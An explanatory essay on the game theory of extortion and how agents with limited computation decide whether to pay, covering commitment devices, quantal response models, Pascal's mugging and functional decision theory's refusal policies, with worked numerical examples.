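# How agents with limited computation handle credible threats of extortion

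## What extortion is and what makes a threat credible

Extortion is obtaining money, or anything else of value, by threatening to harm someone if they refuse to hand it over. Examples include kidnapping for ransom, protection rackets and ransomware. Blackmail, in the narrow sense, is extortion in which the threatened harm is the release of damaging information, though writers on game theory often use the two words interchangeably. Extortion has interested economists and philosophers since the 1950s because it is not obvious why anyone should believe the threat. Once the target has refused, carrying it out usually leaves the threatener worse off.

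*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an analysis on a website about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), gives a small example that has most of the features that matter. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, care only about their own money, and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She announces that she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

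Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he had first given in March 1959, reduced situations like this to a game in which each side has two choices. The target complies or resists; the threatener accepts that answer or punishes. With Alice's and Bob's money filled in, the outcomes are:

| | Alice accepts | Alice punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Bob complies | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $10,500, Bob $0 |
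| Bob resists | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

In either row Alice is $500 better off accepting. Ellsberg thought this was typical of threats. In his view, threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off, or is even irrational, so the threatener must find a way to make them plausible enough.

### How plausible is plausible enough

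Less than one might expect. Let D be the demand, H the harm, and q the probability that Alice presses the button if Bob refuses. Paying costs Bob D for certain, while refusing costs him qH on average, so he does better to pay when

q > D/H.

This is his paying threshold, which here is $1,000/$10,000, or 10%. Even if Bob believes that Alice would back down seven times out of eight, he loses less on average by paying.

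The formula assumes that paying stops Alice from pressing the button. If there is a 5% chance that she presses it anyway, paying costs Bob $1,450 on average and the threshold rises to 14.5%. The formula also assumes that giving in costs Bob only the sum demanded. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion analysis on the same site, points out that paying can invite other threateners. If Bob expects that to cost him a further $2,000, his threshold is 30%, even if paying is certain to stop Alice.

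Alice has a calculation of her own. Suppose she makes the same threat to many people like Bob, a share p of them pay, and each execution costs her c. She collects D from everyone who pays and spends qc, on average, on everyone who refuses. She breaks even when pD = (1 − p)qc, which gives a break-even compliance rate of

p* = qc/(D + qc).

If she always carries out the threat, p* is 500/1,500, so a third of her targets must pay for her to break even. If she carries it out 12% of the time, p* is 60/1,060, or 5.7%, so she profits if one target in seventeen pays. Because 12% is still above Bob's threshold, he would pay even if he knew how often she carries it out. Carrying out the threat 12% of the time instead of always therefore cuts her expected cost when a target refuses from $500 to $60, without changing the target's best reply.

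Bluffing is limited by what targets believe. If 12 of 100 threateners really would press the button out of spite and the rest are bluffing, a target who cannot tell them apart faces q = 12% and pays. Adding 30 more bluffers lowers q to about 9%, and a target who knows the proportions stops paying any of them. Making a threat may also take preparation or damage the threatener's reputation. If this costs Alice $100 per threat before the target responds, her break-even rate at 12% execution rises from 5.7% to about 15%.

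*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* compares the same quantities as ratios and suggests that extortion works well only when all of them favour the threatener. Alice's possible gain should exceed her possible loss (here the ratio is 2). What Bob loses by paying should be less than the additional amount he would lose if she pressed the button (0.11). And the threat should hurt Bob more than it hurts Alice (20). The last condition is redundant, because the first two imply that the threat would hurt Bob more than twice as much as it would hurt Alice. The economist Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, denies that a threat must hurt its target more than the threatener. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat will work if the other driver believes it. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* says that if Alice's button also destroyed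 all of her own money, her threat would lack credibility because it would harm both equally. The problem may instead be the high break-even rate. Alice would be risking $10,000 to gain $1,000, so if she always followed through, she would need ten out of eleven targets to pay to break even.

Bob may also be able to threaten Alice. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives him a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and assumes he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would then cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Her break-even rate under certain execution rises from 33% to 71%, while Bob's paying threshold falls from 10% to 9%. The counterthreat therefore helps Bob by discouraging Alice from threatening him, but if she does so anyway, he has slightly more reason to pay. His counterthreat is also no easier to believe than her threat,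 since he would be spending $1,000 on revenge after losing everything.

### The argument that nobody should believe Alice

The analysis so far takes q as given. In standard game theory, q is zero for a single threat that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out, provided both players are rational and know each other's payoffs.

The reasoning is backward induction, which starts from the last decision in a game and works towards the first. Alice decides last. If Bob has refused, she has $9,500 if she presses the button and $10,000 if she does not, so she does not press it. If he has paid, she does not press it either. Bob can foresee this, so he refuses, because refusing leaves him with $10,000 and paying leaves him with $9,000. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to make the threat.

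Another pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Alice plans to press the button if and only if Bob refuses, and Bob pays. Given her plan, Bob would lose by refusing. Given that he pays, Alice loses nothing by keeping her plan, because she never has to act on it. But if Bob refused, she would do better not to press the button. Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter requirement in 1965, subgame perfection, under which the players' strategies must form an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. Alice's plan fails this requirement at the point where Bob has refused. One-off threats that would hurt the threatener to carry out generally fail for the same reason.

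The argument assumes that the encounter happens once, that Alice's payoffs are exactly those in the table, that nobody can alter them beforehand, and that Bob knows all this and trusts Alice to reason correctly. Threateners make threats credible by violating one of these assumptions.

### How threateners make threats credible

Schelling distinguishes two kinds of statement that are both called threats. A shop that says it will cut prices if its competitor does may only be reporting what it would want to do anyway. Alice, by contrast, threatens an act that she never has an incentive to perform. But she does have an incentive to bind herself to perform it, because the threat is what gets her the money, and if it works she doesn't have to carry it out.

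Alice can bind herself by attaching a penalty to backing down. Schelling notes that the penalty only has to be larger than what she would save by not following through. Suppose she deposits $600 with a third party, who will keep it if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. If Bob refuses, pressing still costs her $500 and leaves her with $9,500, but not pressing leaves her with $9,400, so she would press. Her threat now survives backward induction. Bob would have $9,000 if he paid and nothing if he refused, so he pays. Alice gets her deposit back and ends with $11,000.

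For this to work, Bob must learn of the deposit before he answers, just as a racketeer must find a customer at home to sell him protection. Alice must also be unable to get the deposit back just by asking, because once Bob has refused, the threat has lost its purpose and both of them would like to undo the commitment. Schelling therefore advises threateners to leave themselves as little discretion as possible, since any loophole the target can see weakens the threat. His other devices include handing the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat, and driving too fast to stop. All of them leave the target with the last chance to avert the damage.

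Repetition can also make a threat credible, because a threatener who expects further encounters may carry out a threat at a loss now so that later ones are believed. Schelling adds that a threatener can get some of this effect within a single dispute by dividing a large threat into small ones. If Alice could destroy Bob's money $1,000 at a time, at a cost to herself of $50 each time, she could inflict the first loss cheaply and give Bob some evidence about whether she would inflict the rest.

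Some people want to punish those who refuse them. If hurting Bob after he refuses is worth more than $500 to Alice, then pressing the button is her best move at that point, and her threat satisfies subgame perfection without any deposit. Threateners who don't want to punish can pretend that they do, although Schelling suspects that people who really are vengeful find it easiest to seem vengeful.

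Ellsberg's list of techniques includes irrevocable commitment, forfeits like Alice's deposit, making the target unsure what would be rational for the threatener, and appearing irrational or actually being so, as he thought Hitler was. In an incident of December 1958 that Slate (2013) retells from the lecture, an elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter and passed the teller a note saying that it was acid and that she would splash it on the teller unless she got what she wanted. The teller could not know whether the liquid was acid or whether a person who behaved like this would throw it. Because the money belonged to the bank, the teller would personally lose almost nothing by complying, so the paying threshold was close to zero and the threat needed hardly any credibility to work.

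A threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the victim pays. If Bob expects Alice to press the button whether or not he pays, he has no reason to pay. Alice's promise is credible because pressing after payment would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. Promises are harder to make credible in other cases. Someone who holds an embarrassing secret still holds it after the first payment and can demand more. Schelling describes a kidnapper and a prisoner who would both like the prisoner to go free, and who search for a way to bind the prisoner not to inform.

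### Deterrence, offers and the disputed baseline

Ellsberg classed both blackmail and deterrence as coercion, since each uses a threat to influence someone's choice and each faces the same problem of credibility. They differ in what the threatener wants. A deterrent threat is meant to stop the target from doing something, and if it works, nothing changes. Extortion is meant to make the target hand something over, so the threatener has to start the encounter and set a deadline, and a target who complies ends up worse off than before. *Factors of extortion scenarios* draws a similar distinction between extortion and retaliation, which it defines as harm done in response to an uncooperative or harmful act by the other side. It suggests that people accept retaliation, at least when it is proportionate, for the practical reason that the possibility of retaliation tends to support cooperation,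 while the possibility of extortion leaves most people worse off.

Offers are harder to separate from threats. Once Alice has made her threat, any payment from Bob below $10,000 leaves both of them better off than pressing the button would, as when two traders haggle over a surplus. The same words can also express either an offer or a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

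The usual solution is to compare the proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the two parties had not interacted. The proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less would leave him worse off than the baseline, and an offer otherwise. A customer who declines a holiday package goes without a holiday, as he would have anyway, so the salesman has made an offer. If Bob declines Alice's proposal, he loses $10,000 that he would otherwise have kept, so she has made a threat.

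Philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay "Coercion" shaped the modern debate, used the normal or expected course of events, and saw that "expected" can mean either what one predicts or what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave regularly proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr extended this to every case, with the awkward result that an employer who would dismiss a shirking worker is making a coercive threat, because the worker would rather be paid for nothing. Alan Wertheimer always used a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought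 to be, and it coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. Harry Frankfurt also objected to using the normal course of events. As the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than usual, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away the proposer's own contribution.

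A more radical doubt is whether anything in the structure of a decision corresponds to "blackmail" at all. By the time Bob has to choose, Alice has already made her threat. The world in which she left him alone is no longer available, and it is hard to say why he should compare anything with it. Without that comparison, refraining from blowing up someone's car looks like a gift. On this view, people call a proposal blackmail when they already feel intuitively that they should refuse it. The advice never to give in to blackmail would then be nearly empty, because it depends on sorting proposals into blackmail and trade, and nobody has explained how to do that.

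The reply is that Alice could have left Bob alone, even if that outcome is no longer available to him, and that what she expects him to do affects whether she leaves him alone. Bob gains from being known to refuse threats, because threateners then have reason to go elsewhere, but he loses from being known to refuse to buy anything, because sellers go elsewhere. This suggests defining the baseline as what the other party would have done if she had thought Bob could not respond to incentives. Critics object that everyone responds to something, so it is unclear what such a Bob would be like. A threatener might also cultivate a real love of destruction, so that her threat could pass for an offer to hold back. The definition counts as blackmail some things most people would not, such as the state's threat to imprison thieves, and it misses some cases that many people would call extortion. For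 example, if a bystander who would by default walk past a drowning child asks for $1,000 to pull him out, the bystander is making an offer under this definition.

For Alice's button the reply seems good enough. She would have no reason to press it if nobody ever paid, and this follows from her incentives, without any moral premise. The doubt is stronger in cases where people disagree about what counts as extortion. When firefighters strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public, and each is right relative to some baseline. A rule against giving in to extortion has the same problem, because two parties may both follow it and each see the other's proposal as the threat.

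### What a bounded agent is

In the backward induction argument, Bob knows Alice's payoffs, foresees every consequence and can do any calculation without effort. Economists' models of perfect rationality assume much the same. In 1955 Herbert Simon proposed replacing them with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the field that grew from his proposal. It quotes a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under strict theory, he must compute the digit even when the computation costs more than the prize. Bob faces the same problem if finding out whether Alice's button works would cost him more than the $1,000 she wants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* adds limits on memory and attention.

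A bounded agent, then, is one whose computation, memory, time or information is too limited to work out the best response to every situation. Each limit does something different to the target of a threat:

- Computation: Bob cannot follow "she expects that I expect" indefinitely, and must answer from wherever he stops.
- Memory: he keeps only part of the record of who threatened and who followed through, so his estimate of q rests on a few cases.
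- Time: the deadline may arrive before he has finished checking the threat.
- Information: he cannot see Alice's costs, her temper or the wiring of the button, so a bluff and a real threat can look identical.

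## How a target with limited computation decides whether to pay

Bob should pay if q is above D/H. To decide, he must notice that Alice is threatening him, estimate how likely she is to press the button (q) and how much he would lose (H), compare that loss with her price (D), and answer before her deadline. An agent with limited computation can make mistakes at each of these steps, and usually uses shortcuts to complete them.

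### Recognising the threat and estimating its probability

A target with limited computation can be unable to read the proof that a threat is binding. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) discusses a player who commits to one of two choices by sending an encrypted string. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out her choice from the string, but to a limited agent, the strings for both choices look like random noise. If Alice sent Bob such a string as proof that she had bound herself, he would have all the information he needed but could not work out whether she had to carry out her threat.

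Halpern and colleagues also point out that a limited player may have no best response. For every program that tries to break a code, another may do slightly better by running a little longer. They therefore accept a strategy if no feasible alternative improves on it by more than a negligible amount. People use a cruder method, which Herbert Simon called satisficing: they set a standard in advance and take the first option that meets it. Bob might check Alice's story for an hour and then act on what he believes at that point.

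How much checking is worthwhile depends on what Bob could learn. Suppose he thinks that threateners like Alice follow through either 8% or 12% of the time, with equal odds. Finding out which rate is correct would save him only $100 on average. Finding out whether Alice herself will follow through is worth far more. If 12% of threateners are certain to follow through and the rest are bluffing, paying every time costs him $1,000 per threat, while paying only the real ones would cost $120 on average, so he could spend up to $880 per threat on telling them apart.

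If he cannot tell them apart, he has to go by the record. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies games in which a leader sticks to a random rule and a follower, who sees only a few of her past choices, treats the frequencies he has seen as the true ones. Suppose Bob knows how Alice treated the last eight people who refused her. If her true rate is 12%, there is a 36% chance that she pressed none of them, which would lead Bob to wrongly refuse. If her true rate is 8%, there is a 49% chance that she pressed at least one, which would put Bob's estimate at 12.5% or more and lead him to wrongly pay. Even with a hundred cases, he would estimate a true rate of 12% at 10% or lower about a third of the time.

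Alice can protect herself against this. Muthukumar and Sahai show that in most games where the players' interests are not completely opposed, the leader's ideal random rule loses its value once the follower's information is even slightly imperfect. The leader does better with a rule slightly inside the region where the follower responds as she wants. For Alice, that means following through more often than she strictly needs to. If she follows through 20% of the time, a Bob who has seen a hundred cases will wrongly refuse less than 1% of the time. Each refusal then costs her $100 on average, compared with $60 at a rate of 12%.

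Bob also needs to know whether paying will make him safe. In *Kidnapping Model*, Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) note that the authorities usually try harder to catch a kidnapper who has killed his hostage. The model they extend, by Reinhard Selten, assumes the same risk of capture whether he frees or kills the hostage. A family that knows killing adds to the risk can ask what the kidnapper would gain by it after collecting the money. This is easier than estimating from a handful of cases how often kidnappers kill hostages after being paid. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) applies the same reasoning to criminals who encrypt people's files and sell them the key. These criminals should always return the files to those who pay, unless doing so is very costly, because people will pay more if they expect to get their files back. Reasoning from incentives is less reliable with a criminal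 who does not expect to have any more victims.

### Estimating the harm and making the comparison

Unlike Bob, who knows he would lose $10,000, a company whose customer records have leaked may not know what the leak will cost. *Taming the Ransomware Threats* (2024) uses prospect theory to describe how attackers exploit this uncertainty. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give too much weight to some probabilities. The attackers list the data they hold and talk about leaks, further attacks and the failure of the business, so that the ransom looks small by comparison.

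The wording of a demand matters too. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* predicts that victims will pay more when criminals stress that the files will be lost forever without payment than when they stress that payment will restore them. Both wordings describe the same D and H, so a target that calculated perfectly would respond to them in the same way. But if the emphasis on loss makes an 8% chance feel like 12%, Bob will pay when he should refuse.

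### Thinking a few steps ahead

Bob's estimate of q also depends on how far he follows Alice's reasoning. In level-k models, each player reasons for a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule without considering the other player, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 player, and so on.

Suppose a level-0 Alice does whatever she said she would do. A level-1 Bob expects her to press if he refuses, so he pays. A level-2 Alice expects him to pay, so she makes the threat, but if he surprises her by refusing, she has no reason to press. A level-3 Bob foresees this and refuses. A level-4 Alice expects his refusal and leaves him alone. Bob reaches the backward induction answer only at level 3. The result is the same if the level-0 Alice tosses a coin instead of keeping her word, because a 50% chance that she presses is still far above the threshold at which Bob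 pays.

Thinking further ahead is not always safer. If Alice is at level 0 and keeps her word, a level-3 Bob who refuses loses $10,000. He should refuse only if he is more than 90% sure that she will reconsider after he does.

Experiments with the centipede game suggest that most people do not follow backward induction all the way. Two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a sum of money, which ends the game, or pass, which makes the sum grow. In an example from *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), the first player can take $4 and leave $1. If she passes, the second player can take $8 and leave $2. Both know when the game will end, so by backward induction the first player should take the $4 at once. In laboratory experiments (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992), fewer than 10% did so, even after playing repeatedly with changing partners.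 When other experimenters raised the potential payoffs to thousands of dollars, players took the money earlier more often, but taking it at once was still not the norm.

This game is only indirect evidence about extortion, because it involves no threats and a player may pass because they are generous or hope for a larger share. But it does suggest that Alice need not abandon a threat just because a perfect reasoner would refuse to pay.

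### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

Another way to model limited ability is to suppose that Bob compares the right quantities but sometimes chooses the worse option, and does so less often when the mistake would be expensive. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of games on this idea. It goes back to psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter and found that they erred mostly when the lights were nearly equal. In the most common version, Bob's chance of paying is

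P(pay) = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(qH − D))).

Here qH − D is the amount that paying saves him on average, and λ is his precision. If λ is 0, he pays half the time, whatever the value of qH − D. As λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing the better option. When the two options are equally good, he pays half the time at any λ. Researchers also use this rule in security games. For example, *Beyond Best Response* (2026) applies it to an attacker deciding which of several targets to attack.

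With λ = 0.005 per dollar, a value chosen only for illustration, the results for Alice and Bob are:

| How often Alice follows through (q) | Average saving to Bob from paying | Chance that Bob pays | Alice's break-even rate | Alice's average profit per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1,000 | 0.7% | 0% | $7 |
| 8% | −$200 | 27% | 3.8% | $240 |
| 12% | $200 | 73% | 5.7% | $715 |
| 20% | $1,000 | 99% | 9.1% | $993 |

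When there is an 8% chance that Alice will follow through, Bob should refuse to pay, and she would lose $40 per threat if he always refused. But he pays 27% of the time, about seven times the rate she needs to break even. Even if he knows that she never follows through, she makes a profit as long as a threat costs her less than about $7 to send. Above the threshold, noise reduces her income. At 12%, she loses more than a quarter of the payments that Bob would make if he calculated exactly.

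Once Alice has threatened Bob, making mistakes 8% of the time raises his average loss only from $800 to $854. But his mistakes also give Alice a reason to threaten him in the first place, so they cost him the whole $854.

Noise in targets' decisions also lets more bluffers make a profit. Suppose again that there are 12 spiteful threateners, and that each threat costs $100 to make, so bluffing is profitable as long as more than 10% of targets give in. If targets make no mistakes, bluffing stays profitable until there are about 108 bluffers. With λ = 0.005, it stays profitable until there are about 202, because targets keep paying more than 10% of the time until q, the share of threateners who are spiteful, falls to 5.6%.

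In a quantal response equilibrium, both players make mistakes and each allows for the other's. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), McKelvey and Palfrey extended the theory to games in which players take turns, and found that it could account for behaviour in the centipede game that earlier work had attributed to altruism. Pressing costs Alice $500, so at the same precision she would press by mistake 7.6% of the time, whether or not Bob had paid. Her mistakes therefore don't make her threat credible, because paying would not make Bob any safer. Allowing for this, he pays only about 1% of the time.

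Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, object that the theory can fit any behaviour because its general form lets errors follow almost any pattern. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is no longer true when the errors for each option are independent and follow the same distribution, as nearly all applications assume. That assumption may not suit threats. A frightened target could err mostly towards paying, and would then pay more than half the time at his threshold. If so, the table understates what Alice can earn.

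### Deadlines and too many threats at once

A deadline gives Bob less time to correct his mistakes. *Taming the Ransomware Threats* mentions attackers who double the ransom after seven days, and adds that the hurry often leaves organisations too little time to work out what the attack will cost them.

Suppose Alice says that her price will rise from $1,000 to $2,000 after a week, and Bob puts q at 12%. He is tempted to pay now. If he waits and finds out whether she is bluffing, he will pay $2,000 only in the 12% of cases where she is not bluffing, or $240 on average. If he waits and learns nothing, refusing will cost him $1,200 on average, which is better than paying $2,000. Waiting is therefore better than paying now if he has more than a 21% chance of learning the truth within the week. Someone in a hurry is unlikely to work this out, and may pay only because the price is about to go up.

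Several threats at once are harder still. Suppose five people like Alice each threaten to destroy whatever money Bob has left, and each would independently follow through 12% of the time. Any one of these threats would be worth paying off on its own, but paying all five costs $5,000, which is more than the roughly $4,720 Bob would lose on average by refusing them all. He does best by paying two and refusing three, which costs about $4,550 on average. If the threats differed in size and credibility, Bob would have 32 combinations to compare, and with ten threats he would have 1,024. He will probably use a simpler rule, such as paying whoever frightens him most, which rewards threateners for being frightening.

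*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a "threat auction", in which several threateners try to outbid one another with ever larger threats against the same target. It tentatively concludes that such auctions would not work very well, because a target who faces many threats has more reason to refuse them all. A target who refuses every threat when there are too many to judge is therefore harder to exploit than one who tries to judge each threat and runs out of time.

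### When not receiving a threat helps

A threat cannot influence someone who never receives it or does not understand it. Schelling gives an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo intends to execute a prisoner and has no reason to torture him. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for his life, Angelo demands that she sleep with him and threatens to torture her brother if she refuses. Torture is useful to Angelo only because someone who cares about the prisoner is now there to hear the threat, so she would have done better to stay away.

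Schelling sees the same advantage in a child crying too loudly to hear what will happen if he doesn't stop, and in troops who do not speak the language of the crowd they face. He says a person could in principle escape extortion by drugging his brain, conspicuously isolating himself, or breaking the hand he signs cheques with. The secret ballot protects voters in a related way. A voter can hear a threat, but he cannot prove how he voted, so nobody can make a punishment depend on his vote.

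Ignoring threats protects a target only if the threatener knows that the message is not getting through. If Bob never opens Alice's letter but she thinks he has read it, she will take his silence for a refusal. This costs him $1,200 on average if she follows through with probability q = 12%, and $10,000 if she always does, when he could have paid $1,000. For this reason Schelling wants soldiers facing a riot to avoid eye contact and show no reaction to jeers, so that the crowd can see that threats are useless. Bob would likewise have to make it obvious that he does not read such letters, and he would miss any honest warnings among them. His protection also fails if Alice can force him to receive the message, which is one of the conditions that *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists.

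### Enormous harms with tiny probabilities

If Bob cannot check how much harm Alice could do, she can exaggerate it. Each time she doubles H and he believes her, she halves the threshold probability above which he should pay. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives an extreme case, in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is larger still.

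A stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless he is paid is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky worried that an AI would still give the threat a small probability and act on it. He had in mind an AI that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis gets a starting probability of roughly 2^−n if the shortest program describing it is n bits long. Magic powers take many bits to describe, but enormous numbers can take very few, as they do in Knuth's up-arrow notation. If adding one more arrow to the number of victims adds ten bits, the hypothesis becomes about a thousand times less probable, but the number of victims grows by a far larger factor. An agent that maximises expected value will therefore pay anyone who can name a large enough number.

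One commenter on the post objected that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. But they would have to cancel exactly, because any remaining difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would still determine whether to pay. The risk of attracting other muggers is not enough reason to refuse either, because a million more muggings would cost $5 million, which is far less than the harm the stranger describes.

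*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as an offer and adds numbers. A mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. At first Pascal sensibly resists, because he finds larger promises less believable. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is nearly 100 days, and he hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it was to settle on a single probability before he heard the size of the promise.

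One remedy is to limit how good or bad the agent can rate any outcome. Any limit below 10 quadrillion happy days would let Pascal keep his wallet. But an agent with such a limit rates a disaster near the limit and one a thousand times worse as almost equally bad, even when both are real and likely. A mugger can also succeed with a less extravagant story that the agent finds easier to believe.

Another approach is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to do this, but concedes that the choice of cut-off remains somewhat arbitrary. Using a cut-off also makes decisions depend on how finely one divides a risk. With a cut-off of one in a million, Bob would ignore a one-in-two-million chance of losing everything. If he ignored two million independent risks of that size, he would have a 63% chance of losing everything.

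A third approach gives large claims a lower starting probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability that one person can decide the fate of a huge number of others, roughly in proportion to that number. The expected harm then stops growing as the mugger names larger numbers. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes Yudkowsky's objection that this could also penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously. Someone who really could decide the fate of that many people might need an impossible amount of evidence to believe it. In the original post, Yudkowsky had considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation, but he doubted this too, because it would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

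*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. In the continuation, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his expected utilities. A limited agent has good reason to do this, because nobody can reliably tell one chance in 10 quadrillion from one in 10 quintillion, and at the lower probability the mugger's offer is bad. But the true probability could also be higher than Pascal's estimate, so the possibility of error does not by itself give him a reason to refuse.

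## Deciding in advance to refuse, always or with some probability

So far, Bob has started thinking only when Alice's threat arrives. By then, his answer can affect whether she presses the button, but not whether she threatens him. If he decides earlier and Alice can foresee his answer, it affects both.

A refusal policy is a rule, adopted before any threat arrives, that sets when and how often a target will refuse. Suppose that Alice always carries out her threats, threatens only people who will pay, and never misjudges anyone. Once she has threatened Bob, he loses $1,000 by paying and $10,000 by refusing. If he chooses a policy before she decides whether to threaten him, paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him nothing, because she leaves refusers alone. But whenever Bob has to apply a refusal policy, he would lose less by breaking it.

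### What the decision theories advise

Whether he should break it depends on which theory of rational choice is right. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it picks the action with the best effects. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) describes an FDT agent as asking which output of its decision algorithm would have the best effects, counting every place where that algorithm runs. If Alice predicts Bob by working through his reasoning, his algorithm also runs in her model of him, so she has already reached the same conclusion he will and acted on it.

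*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a philosophy journal, defends FDT and describes it as a generalisation of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a policy, meaning a plan for what to do after each thing it might observe, and rates policies using the probabilities it held before observing anything. If Bob follows UDT, he can still plan to answer different letters differently, but when a threatening letter arrives, he still gives weight to the cases in which no letter would have come.

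The theories imply different choices in a case called Mechanical Blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) takes the case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so the target has no reason to hope she is bluffing. She runs it only if she predicts that he will pay, and her predictions are never wrong.

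EDT and CDT agents pay because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely blackmail them. Both agents would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing. An FDT agent reasons that if its procedure for answering such letters produces "pay", the blackmailer will foresee this and blackmail it, and it will lose $1,000. If the procedure produces "refuse", she will foresee that and never run the program. The agent therefore refuses, so it receives no letter. A UDT agent reaches the same answer by comparing policies.

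EDT agents will even pay people who have not threatened them. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays. But owners who would pay have termites just as often as owners who would refuse, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the house is sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

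### How good the predictions have to be

Real threateners misjudge people. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by supposing that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs $900 on average, against $1,000 for paying, so an FDT agent still refuses, even with the letter in its hand and knowing that the prediction was wrong. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and the same agent would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, which must be a slip.)

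This calculation assumes that people who would pay always receive a threat. Suppose instead that the threatener predicts payers and refusers equally well, and is right about each with probability a. A payer then receives a threat with probability a and loses D. A refuser receives one with probability 1 − a and loses H, if she always carries it out. Refusing is the better policy when

(1 − a)H < aD,

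which means that a must be greater than H/(H + D). In Mechanical Blackmail this is 99.9%. For Alice and Bob it is 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. If Alice is right 95% of the time, a policy of paying costs Bob $950 on average and a policy of refusing costs him $500, so becoming a reliable refuser is worth up to $450 to him. If she is right only 80% of the time, the figures are $800 and $2,000, and he should pay.

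Bob needs less accuracy from her if she sometimes backs down. Putting qH in place of H and rearranging, refusing is the better policy when

q < (D/H) × a/(1 − a).

The first factor is Bob's old paying threshold of 10%. If Alice's predictions are no better than a coin toss, the second factor is 1 and his threshold stays at 10%. It doubles to 20% if she is right two times out of three, and rises to 40% if she is right 80% of the time. So as Alice's predictions improve, Bob has reason to refuse threats that are more credible.

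A single figure for accuracy can mislead Bob, though. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people in his town pay, and that Alice, who knows nothing else about them, predicts that everyone will. She is right 95% of the time, which looks good enough, but she still threatens every refuser, so refusing would not protect Bob from her threats. He needs to know how much less often threateners approach refusers than payers. If Alice always carries out her threats, refusing is the better policy only if a refuser receives less than a tenth as many threats as a payer.

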